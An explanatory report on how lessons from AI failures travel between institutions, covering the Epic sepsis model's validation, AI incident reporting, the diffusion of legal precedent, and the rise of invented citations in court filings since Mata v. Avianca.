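# How Lessons from AI Failures Spread Between Courts, Hospitals and Government Agencies

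## How a failure in one place becomes a lesson in another

Courts, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, flag patients at risk, draft notes and check benefit claims. In many countries, no single authority runs all the hospitals or all the courts from day to day. Each institution picks its own tools and sets its own rules, so an error in one can recur in another that never heard about it. News of an error can spread through several regular channels: published judgments, medical safety reports, audits and public inquiries, databases of AI failures, legally required notices, and lawsuits. These channels matter because testing before release does not catch everything. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent all harm, and that adverse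 event reports let governments see the harm that occurs in use.

One American hospital's experience shows what has to happen before another hospital can learn from a failure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting far too many.

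The following year, researchers at the university published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model's accuracy on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if one stay with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would give the sepsis case the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported much better performance.

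### Six stages between an error and a change elsewhere

Before an AI error at one hospital can change practice at another, somebody at the first must notice the error, attribute it to the AI system and record it. The first hospital must then disclose the error outside the organization, and the second must find the disclosure and act on it.

Errors are hard to notice because a wrong score looks just like a right one. If the model rates a patient as low risk and the patient develops sepsis overnight, nurses will have had no alert to question. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, published a small survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure whether they had.

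The next step is to identify the cause of the failure, which was unclear in the Michigan case from the start. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) give two possible explanations for the flood of alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pandemic may have changed the mix of patients so much that the model stopped working well, or the remaining patients may have been sicker, in which case many alerts were correct but there were still too many to handle. Their study counted alerts and did not test accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The accuracy test was itself disputed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. The two sides disagree about when sepsis begins, and Epic had relied on billing codes.

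That dispute was between the developer of an AI system (Epic) and its deployer (the hospital that used it). Each sees things the other does not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the warning signs of an AI failure are often scattered across several organisations, none of which can see them all.

Staff may notice an error and correctly identify its cause, but only mention it at shift change. A record that someone who wasn't there could use later should include which version ran, with what settings, and what the staff did with the output. Disclosure then shares that record outside the institution. Michigan had researchers who could write a journal article, but a small rural hospital probably does not. It could send a report to ECRI, which investigates in confidence and tells the sender what it found. If ECRI identifies a safety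 risk, it informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators through a hazard report. But according to ECRI, no central mechanism in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient.

Finding a paper is a separate stage because publication does not ensure that the people who need it will see it. The title of the Michigan accuracy study refers to "a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model" without naming Epic, so a safety officer who scanned titles for the product would have missed it.

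### The arithmetic of the chain

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly lessons disappear. Each probability below is the chance that a stage succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have.

| Stage | Invented probability | Errors remaining out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the error | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| They attribute it to the AI system | 0.3 | 1,500 |
| They record it | 0.5 | 750 |
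| The hospital discloses it outside | 0.2 | 150 |
| A given peer hospital finds it | 0.2 | 30 |
| The peer acts on it | 0.5 | 15 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, so 9,985 of every 10,000 errors are lost. None of the six figures looks scandalous by itself. Many safety managers would accept noticing half of all errors and writing down half of the attributed ones.

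Doubling the probability at any one stage doubles the result, to 0.3%, but some stages have more room for improvement than others. The probability of noticing a failure starts at 0.5, so it can at most double, while the probability of disclosure starts at 0.2 and could in principle rise fivefold. The calculation also assumes that a change at one stage doesn't affect later ones, which may be false. If a hospital doubles its records by accepting one-line reports, for example, each report may be less useful to its peers.

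An error is more likely to change practice elsewhere if it recurs. If a tool makes 1,000 such errors and each has an independent 0.15% chance of changing practice at the peer hospital, the chance that at least one does so is about 78%. Common faults in widely used products therefore have a fair chance of becoming known elsewhere, while a rare fault can kill someone without anyone outside the ward learning of it. Real errors are not independent, however, because staff who overlook a fault once tend to overlook it again.

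A second channel also makes a lesson more likely to arrive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one channel delivers a lesson 10% of the time and another, independently, 20% of the time. Both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so at least one succeeds 28% of the time. The total is less than 30% because both channels deliver the same lesson 2% of the time, and adding the two rates would count those cases twice.

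The assumption of independence is weak here too, because most channels begin with the same nurse or clerk. If both channels depend on somebody noticing the error, and this happens half the time, then overall success rates of 10% and 20% imply rates of 20% and 40% once the error is noticed. At least one channel then succeeds 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 26% of the time. Adding more channels of this kind could not raise the figure above 50%, because half the errors go unnoticed.

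### Who notices, who publishes, who listens

Courts, hospitals and agencies count as decentralised institutions because bodies of the same kind make their own decisions, without a common superior directing their daily practice. The degree of decentralisation varies. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using a revised version of its sepsis model in 731 hospitals, an average of nearly eight each. An organisation's head office can change practice in all its hospitals with one decision, but nobody can do that across organisations. An appeal court can bind the courts below it on a point of law, but it does not run their offices, and it has to wait for somebody to appeal.

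The three kinds of institution differ in where their chains tend to break.

| | Who is placed to notice | Who must publish | Who must listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | The opposing side and the judge, who both read what a lawyer files | Judges, who commonly give reasons, many of them in public | Lower courts in the same hierarchy, on points of law |
| Hospitals | Nurses, doctors and pharmacists; the patient seldom sees the output | Often nobody, although some device problems carry a duty to report | Other hospitals only if a regulator steps in |
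| Agencies | The person who loses a benefit or receives a bill, often unaware that software played a part | Auditors and inquiries, usually long afterwards | The agency itself, if a court or legislature orders it; agencies elsewhere have no such duty |

In court, opposing parties have a motive to check each other's work and a public place to report what they find. Hospital nurses have neither. People who deal with government agencies have the motive, but may not know there is an AI system to complain about.

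### Incidents, near misses and the trouble with counting

What enters a channel depends on what its operators count as a failure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, offers a working definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

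- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Misuse and use for a purpose the developer never intended both count. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard" instead.

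Under these definitions, a sepsis alert that a nurse reads and rightly dismisses is not an incident. It becomes one if the stream of false alerts delays another patient's treatment and the delay harms that patient. The pause at Michigan fits the hazard category better because the published record includes no injury.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an AI tool suggests ten times the correct dose of a drug and a pharmacist spots the error before the drug is injected. The fault in the tool is the same as if the patient had died. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while some incident databases include them and statutes have their own definitions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should make near misses easy to report and treat them as data about the health of the whole system. Other high-risk industries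 routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near misses can also easily go unrecorded because nobody is hurt and work continues.

Under-reporting is the gap between the events that occur and those that enter a reporting system. A hospital might have 40 AI errors a year, of which staff report 4. If staff report 12 after a training course and there are still 40 errors, anyone reading only the reports would conclude that the tool had become three times as dangerous, when in fact staff were reporting more of the same number of errors. Public databases that rely on the press also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data.

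Even complete reporting would leave the problem of the missing denominator, the absence of a figure for total use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. Their point amounts to a simple product:

reports = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

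If reports double, any of the three may have doubled. The sepsis alerts are easier to interpret because the number of patients is also known. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share who set off an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. But for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

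### Knowing about a failure and acting on it

In 2022 Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let hospitals tune it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in four US health systems and found the new one better at every site. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan accuracy study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

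Some of those hundred cases may be failures to learn, but others may be reasonable decisions to keep the model. The original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems in the 2026 comparison. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. A hospital near the top of the range could know about Michigan's experience, test the model on its own patients and reasonably keep it for a while, and outsiders could not tell it from a hospital that never checked how well the model worked.

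Designers of reporting systems have mostly worked on how organisations find out about failures, rather than how they act on them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's framework, which is meant to help organisations learn from harms identified elsewhere in the world but offers no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does include what happens after a report as one of its seven design dimensions. Research on what prompts organisations to learn from others' failures is a separate literature.

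A peer's response should also depend on whether the lesson concerns a product or a practice. "The original Epic model ranks patients poorly here; consider the new version" is a lesson about a product. It is precise and concerns only the hospitals that use the model. The developer can repair the product once and offer the repair to every customer. The lesson also goes out of date with the next release.

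The lesson that hospitals should test any prediction model on their own patients before relying on its alerts still applies to the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, although both had tuned the model locally. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's setting. Even at the right threshold, between 74% and 87% of flagged hospital visits did not involve sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to run its own validation.

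A court has no use for a sepsis model, but it can also apply the lesson about practice by checking an AI tool's output on its own cases before anyone relies on it. Confirming that a court has done this is much harder than confirming which version of a program a hospital runs.

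## How precedent spreads between courts

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court uses to decide a similar case. Suppose a patient in Nebraska dies of sepsis after a hospital's prediction model rated the risk as low, and the hospital had never tested the model on its own patients. The family sues, and Nebraska's highest court rules that relying on an untested model was negligent. An Ohio court deciding a similar case could then adopt the Nebraska court's reasoning, and with it the lesson that hospitals should test prediction models on their own patients before relying on them.

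### From one courtroom to another

Judges rule only on cases that people bring to them. The Nebraska family has to suspect that the software played a part, find a lawyer, file a claim and turn down every offer to settle. If the family accepts an offer, no court rules on the claim. Other courts learn little from a jury verdict, because juries give no reasons. They usually have to learn from a judge's written ruling, often on appeal, which sets out the facts, the legal rule and the reasons for applying it.

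Somebody then has to publish and index the opinion. Thompson, Luo and colleagues describe the process in Ireland in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024). The Courts Service puts written judgments on its website, and commercial databases collect and index them. In a later case, each side's lawyers search for helpful decisions and cite them in a brief. The two sides also give the judge a joint "book of authorities", which contains copies, and often summaries, of some of the judgments they rely on.

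The second court can follow the earlier decision, relying on it as a reason for the result. It can also distinguish the decision by finding a relevant difference in the facts. For example, if the Ohio hospital had tested its model and the Nebraska hospital had not, an Ohio judge could accept the Nebraska rule and still find for the hospital. The court can also reject the decision or not mention it.

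It is harder for a judge to ignore another court's decision than for a hospital manager to ignore a journal article. Dear and Jessen (2007), in *"Followed Rates" and Leading State Cases*, point out that courts often cannot simply ignore a decision that a party's brief relies on. In 2006, for instance, the Supreme Court of California examined an Oregon decision and explained why it would not follow it.

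### Which decisions a court must follow

A court's precedent binds the courts below it. The Irish Supreme Court's decisions bind the Court of Appeal and the High Court, and the Nebraska ruling would bind Nebraska's lower courts. Precedent from another state is normally only persuasive, so an Ohio judge could choose whether to adopt the Nebraska ruling. Harris (1985) writes in *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts* that the fifty state supreme courts have no control over one another's decisions, yet cite each other almost daily. According to Gleason and Howard (2015), a court that borrows precedent gains expert legal reasoning but gives some control over its state's law to judges who do not answer to that state.

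Many decisions have little force even in the court that issued them. US federal appeals courts label nearly 90% of their decisions "unpublished", according to *Invisible Adjudication* (2018). The term now means that a decision does not set a precedent. In *Downright Indifference*, McAlister traces the practice to rising caseloads and describes many of these decisions as short and perfunctory.

Since a 2007 rule change, lawyers have been able to cite unpublished decisions if they can find them. Access to Law's *Legal Information Report 2007-1* (2007) records that by 2005 Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, had collections of these decisions from all thirteen federal appeals courts. *Missing Decisions* (2021) compared the databases with the courts' own counts and found that in most of these courts at least a quarter of the decisions on the merits never reached the databases.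 Researchers had widely assumed that the databases held nearly everything.

The gaps affect some litigants more than others. McAlister (2023) found that people who appeal without a lawyer get much shorter decisions, which are far more likely to be unpublished, and that thousands of these decisions a year do not appear on free court websites. A person who loses a benefit through a software error and cannot afford a lawyer may therefore win an appeal that others with the same problem never see.

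Precedent also matters less in some legal systems. Judges in common-law systems, such as those of Ireland, England and the United States, routinely build on earlier judgments, while judges in civil-law systems mainly apply legislation. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), which mapped 100 million Ukrainian decisions, reports that citations there run mainly from decisions to statutes. The contrast isn't absolute, however. *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (2015) reports that researchers have found citation patterns like those of the US Supreme Court in a sample of Dutch cases.

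### How doctrines moved between American states

The classic study of persuasive precedent, Canon and Baum's *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations* (1981), traced 23 new doctrines in tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. It found that judicial doctrines spread very differently from legislation. Canon and Baum thought a major reason was that courts depend on litigants for opportunities to innovate. A court has to wait for a suitable case before it can adopt a new doctrine, while a legislature can copy a neighbouring state's statute at any time.

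Canon and Baum found that states with more people had more innovative courts, and that neither industry nor urbanisation made a consistent difference once they took population into account. They reasoned that more people bring more lawsuits, which give judges more chances to make new rules. Harris suggests a less direct effect, in which heavy caseloads led states to add intermediate appeals courts and let their top courts choose cases, freeing those courts to concentrate on important ones. On either account, the same AI fault is more likely to produce a new rule in California than in Wyoming, even if it harms the same share of patients in both.

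In *The Transmission of Legal Precedent*, Caldeira (1985) used data from 1975 to analyse citations between state supreme courts. He tested whether distance, similar political culture, a court's prestige and professionalism, and its "legal capital" (its stock of past decisions) could explain which courts cited which. *Actors in the Judicial Process* summarises the wider literature as finding that courts often cite nearby or prestigious peers.

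Harris's study covered a longer period, with more than 18,000 citations between states in 5,976 opinions written from 1870 to 1970. Courts with more legal capital attracted more citations. After 1940, the strongest predictor of citations between two states was how many people moved between them, which Harris treats as a sign of shared regional culture. States of similar size, or with similar levels of industry or urbanisation, did not cite each other more. This is bad for learning from failures, because it suggests that precedent doesn't spread more readily between places with similar economic conditions, where similar problems might arise.

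Researchers disagree about whether doctrines spread by region. Canon and Baum found no regional pattern in their 23 doctrines, but Lutz studied eight in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States* and found clear regional leaders, some of which were not early adopters. The studies measure different things, because a court can cite a neighbour for a routine point without adopting a new doctrine, and it can adopt a doctrine it first read about in a distant state's opinion.

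In *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, Bird and Smythe (2008) tracked when courts adopted new legal rules rather than counting citations. They studied three exceptions to the rule that a US employer may dismiss a worker for any reason. They tested whether a court was more likely to adopt an exception if courts in related states had already done so, using 1,100 observations, one for each state in each year from 1978 to 1999. They compared four ways of defining "related": neighbouring states, census regions, the regions a legal publisher uses for its printed reports, and the federal appeals court circuits.

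For two of the three exceptions, the federal circuit mattered most, even though these were questions of state law and state courts usually decided them. Unemployment, union membership and the size of the workforce had no statistically significant effect. Bird and Smythe suggest that judges in the same circuit may meet at the same conferences and read the same journals, but nobody had measured how much state judges in a circuit talk to each other. Their second study, *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, found that federal circuits also mattered most in the spread of manufacturers' liability for defective products between 1962 and 1987.

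Precedent can spread slowly. In 1959, a California court created one of the employment exceptions, which protects workers dismissed for reasons such as refusing to commit a crime. It did not spread widely until the 1980s, and eventually reached 43 states. Another exception, which holds employers to promises in their staff handbooks, spread much faster. Michigan's highest court adopted it in a highly publicised case in 1980, California followed a year later, and courts in 25 other states had joined them by 1986. But even that took six years, and Epic replaced its original sepsis model four years after releasing it. A ruling about one version of a product could easily arrive after hospitals had stopped using it.

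### Scoring a precedent by its citations

Counting citations is the simplest way to measure a decision's importance, but it treats a citation in a landmark ruling like one in a minor case. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, tried to do better with 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. They borrowed a method from internet search that gives every case two scores. A case has high *inward relevance* if well-grounded cases cite it, and high *outward relevance* if it cites important cases:

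inward score of a case ∝ sum of the outward scores of the cases that cite it

outward score of a case ∝ sum of the inward scores of the cases it cites

Each score depends on the other, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the two sums until the scores settle. Fowler and colleagues illustrate the method with five abortion decisions, each citing all the earlier ones. In the table, every case starts with an outward score of 1.

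| Case | Inward, round 1 | Outward, round 1 | Inward, round 2 | Final inward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe (1973) | 4 | 0 | 30 | 0.66 |
| Akron (1983) | 3 | 4 | 26 | 0.58 |
| Thornburgh (1986) | 2 | 7 | 19 | 0.43 |
| Webster (1989) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Casey (1992) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, a case's inward score is the number of later cases that cite it, so Roe scores 4 and Casey scores 0. Casey's outward score is the sum of the inward scores of the four cases it cites, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. In round 2, Roe's inward score is the sum of the outward scores of the four cases that cite it, 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30. Only the proportions matter, so the computer divides the inward scores by about 45.1 to make their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.66, 0.58, 0.42, 0.22 and 0. Further rounds change each score by at most about 0.01.

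In this small network, the scores rank the cases in the same order as a simple citation count. In a larger network of 83 abortion decisions, Webster and Casey had six citations each, but Webster ranked higher on inward relevance because the cases citing it had higher outward scores.

Fowler and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted later citations. With both measures in the same model, a rise of one standard deviation in inward relevance increased the chance that the Supreme Court would cite a case the following year by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for a similar rise in the plain count. The figures for state courts were 64.4% and 32.6%. But in the federal appeals courts, the plain count was the stronger predictor, at 39.9% against 24.6%.

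Citations are very unevenly spread. The average Supreme Court opinion received 9.1 citations from later opinions of the Court, but the median was 5 and the maximum was 355. Timing explains part of the difference. All four later abortion cases could cite Roe, but only cases decided after Casey could cite Casey. Copying explains another part. Judges can see which precedents earlier judges cited, and *Actors in the Judicial Process* notes that this may influence which ones they cite themselves.

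Copying widens a lead. Suppose a sixth case is added to the table and cites one of the five, with the chance of citing each proportional to its existing citations plus one. Roe's chance is 5 in 15, or 33%, and Casey's is 1 in 15, or about 7%. If the sixth case cites Roe, the chance that a seventh, choosing from the same five, also cites Roe rises to 6 in 16, or 37.5%. Roe's lead grows even if its reasoning is no better than Casey's. In the same way, a thorough opinion on an AI failure could stay obscure because another court published a weaker one first.

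A decision can score high even if judges disapprove of it. Fowler and colleagues deliberately counted critical citations too, because a decision that judges still argue about remains relevant. The Supreme Court can also overrule a high-scoring decision, as it did with Roe and Casey in 2022.

State high court decisions often persuade courts in other states, but few individual decisions persuade many courts. Dear and Jessen measured this using Shepard's Citations, whose editors mark a case as "followed" only when a later opinion relies on it as controlling or persuasive authority. They counted only citations by state courts outside the home state, which excluded most cases where judges had to follow the decision. Between 1940 and 2005, nearly 24,400 state high court decisions were followed at least once, most of them exactly once. California led with 1,260 decisions, but courts elsewhere had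 followed only 160 of them three or more times and 45 of them five or more times.

### What lawyers and judges can find

How publishers group decisions affects which ones people read. In the late nineteenth century, the West Publishing Company began printing state supreme court opinions in seven regional series. Kansas shared a series with California and Hawaii, while neighbouring Missouri was in another. Harris expected courts to own and consult the series that contained their own decisions. In the later years of his study, courts in the same series cited each other more, even after he accounted for his other explanations.

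Lawyers can now search for cases in electronic databases, but the order of the results still matters. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a review of twenty years of research, notes that commercial systems let lawyers follow citations between cases and display them as a network. Yet the review found only two instances in which researchers had used citation networks to rank search results. A lawyer who doesn't already know of a relevant case may have no citations to follow.

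MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* describes an experiment in Ireland showing that an easily found summary can change what courts cite. Fewer than ten Irish cases had Wikipedia articles before the experiment. Thompson and colleagues had law teachers and students write articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. They put 77 of the articles, chosen at random, online in 2019 and 2020, kept the other 77 offline, and compared how citations changed in the two groups.

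Judges cited the decisions with public articles more often, and the articles' wording appeared in their judgments. Because the articles put online were chosen at random, they are the likely cause. The effect appeared in the High Court, where many cases start, but not in the two courts above it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the High Court's heavier caseload makes quick summaries more attractive.

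The High Court already had to follow these Supreme Court decisions where they applied, so even binding precedent depends in practice on somebody finding it. A clear public summary of an AI ruling could therefore help other courts find it, but a wrong summary could spread the same way, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Most of this research starts with published opinions, so it cannot show how many failures never produced one. A simple bargaining model explains which disputes are likely to be missing from the research. Suppose the Nebraska family would receive $500,000 if it won, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. These figures are invented, and each side pays its own costs.

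If both sides think the family has a 60% chance of winning, the family expects to end up with 0.6 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $200,000. The hospital expects to lose 0.6 × $500,000 + $100,000 = $400,000. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial would.

Now suppose the family puts its chance at 90% and the hospital puts it at 40%. The family wants at least $350,000, and the hospital will pay no more than $300,000, so they go to court. In general, the two sides have room to settle unless

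(family's estimate − hospital's estimate) × award > total trial costs

With these figures, their estimates must differ by more than 40 percentage points before a trial makes sense. The clearest failures are therefore among the least likely to produce a precedent. If internal records show that the hospital ignored repeated warnings, both sides may put the family's chance of winning at 95%, and they will settle. Court opinions come disproportionately from disputes where the facts or the law are uncertain, so a judge who reads only opinions will get a distorted picture of how AI tools fail.

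A defendant that expects more claims has another reason to settle. Suppose the hospital in the second example belongs to a large chain, which fears that a published defeat would cost it another $1 million in later cases. With a 40% chance of losing, this adds $400,000 to the expected cost of a trial. The chain will now pay up to $700,000, and the case settles. The more useful a ruling would be to other patients, the more the chain will spend to prevent it, perhaps in return for the family's silence. The chain can still fight the cases it expects to win, which skews the published record in its favour.

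Lawyers also affect which disputes reach court. Bird and Smythe describe how a precedent in one state can encourage a dismissed worker in another to seek a remedy, and then lead a lawyer to take the case, before any judge there hears of the precedent. A first ruling on an AI tool could bring similar failures to light in the same way. Without such a ruling, lawyers may turn down claims that are expensive to prove, leaving courts no chance to set the precedent that would have encouraged those claims.

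### Legal responsibility and technical cause

A court can assign responsibility without finding out why a system failed. In the Nebraska case, the judges need to know that the hospital skipped a test a careful hospital would have run, and that the test would probably have prevented the death. They don't need to know whether the low score came from bad training data, a missing laboratory result or a wrong setting. Another hospital reading the opinion could learn that it should test its model, but not what to repair.

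A defendant's victory is even easier to misread. The family normally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If two explanations for a failure remain equally plausible, as they did for the flood of sepsis alerts at Michigan, the family may fail to prove its case. A hurried reader of the opinion may then mistake the lack of proof for evidence that the tool was safe. The family could also lose because it filed too late, which would not show whether the software was safe.

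But citation counts can understate a ruling's effect. Dear and Jessen observe that a decision on business law may change practice across the country so quickly that the same problem seldom reaches another court. If every hospital began testing its models after the Nebraska ruling, there might be few later cases to cite it. There might also be few citations if hospitals ignored the ruling and patients settled or never sued.

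Precedent is better at spreading lessons about how to test and use AI than lessons about AI products. A lawyer can cite a rule about testing to a judge who would never have read a hospital's safety report. Precedent works most directly when the failure happens in court, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed invented citations in New York in 2023. The judge already had the faulty document and did not have to wait for an injured person to sue.

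## Invented citations in court filings since 2023

An invented citation is a reference to a case, quotation or legal holding that an AI system made up. Lawyers often call it a hallucination. The best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, began as a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their own subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

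On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found they had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for filing them.

Unlike most AI failures, this one became known widely enough for people elsewhere to learn from it. The opposing side noticed the error, the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT, and a judge described what happened in a public opinion that became famous. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), other courts had cited the opinion 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. The lesson was also easy to apply. Researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital records to show that Michigan's sepsis model performed poorly, but a lawyer can find out whether a case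 exists by looking it up. Lawyers kept filing invented citations anyway, which suggests that publicity alone is not enough to stop an AI failure from recurring.

The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis did learn quickly. Castel had attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. Both companies at first loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases, but within days they replaced the text with an image of the document. They now place a warning above any decision that discusses invented citations. By June 2026 only one other court had cited the fake opinion, in a ruling about the same danger. But far more lawyers and litigants write court filings, and each has to learn the lesson separately.

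### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. A decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. A brief with ten fake cases counts once. The database also covers false quotations and real cases cited for points they do not support.

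*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the US figures from the database: 11 decisions in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. The worldwide total was 2,203 in October 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The number of new cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. However, recent figures tend to grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. In late spring, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* quoted his estimate of 350 to 400 cases a quarter, which is lower than his current figures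 for the first two quarters. The decline is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks.

Charlotin had to find the decisions of 2023 and 2024 after the fact and may have missed more of them than of later decisions, so part of the jump from 37 to 524 could come from better searching.

Many errors never reach the database because, as UNC Law Library notes, a case becomes visible only if someone catches the error and the court then reports it. State cases seem especially underrepresented. According to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), state courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation, but in early June 2026 they accounted for only about 340 of the database's 1,058 US cases. State trial judges may put fewer of their rulings where researchers can find them, which is a likelier explanation than people making fewer such errors in state courts.

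### Who files them

People without lawyers form the largest US group. The database's figures for the last two years, as Langham reports them, break down as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| US decisions | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |
| Decisions with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
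| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 | 21 |

Self-represented litigants are hard to reach with any lesson because many file only one lawsuit in their lives and have no reason to read legal news beforehand. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can make up a case. Since most of next year's litigants will be different people, teaching this year's will do little to help them.

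Lawyers have had ample opportunity to hear about *Mata*. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) analysed 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers. The lawyers came from 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were solo practices, another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%. In the 34 cases where the tool was named, about half involved ChatGPT, but some involved AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis.

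Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any sample even if they were no more careless than large firms. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each size of firm files, and nobody has that number. Large firms may also have staff who catch fake cases before a brief is filed. Pfefferkorn's own explanation is that overworked lawyers with little support most need a tool that saves time.

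Some lawyers repeat the error after a personal warning. Five appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing made-up cases and then, as a justice noted, cited more "at the end of the very next sentence". In New York's *LeTennier* case, a lawyer's appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, and NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer submitted many of them after learning of the problem. These lawyers did not need to hear about the problem from another court, because they had already made the mistake themselves.

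A corrected brief can still misdescribe the cases it cites. In a Delaware dispute, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise a brief without checking its citations, and filed a new version the next day. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that they had removed the quotation marks around the fabricated quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

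### Judges and prosecutors

A judge who relies on an invented case does more harm than a lawyer who cites one, because the judge's order takes effect. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that appeared to rest on fake citations from one of the parties. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. Neither the opposing side nor the trial judge had stopped the fake cases before the ruling, and the error came to light only because somebody appealed.

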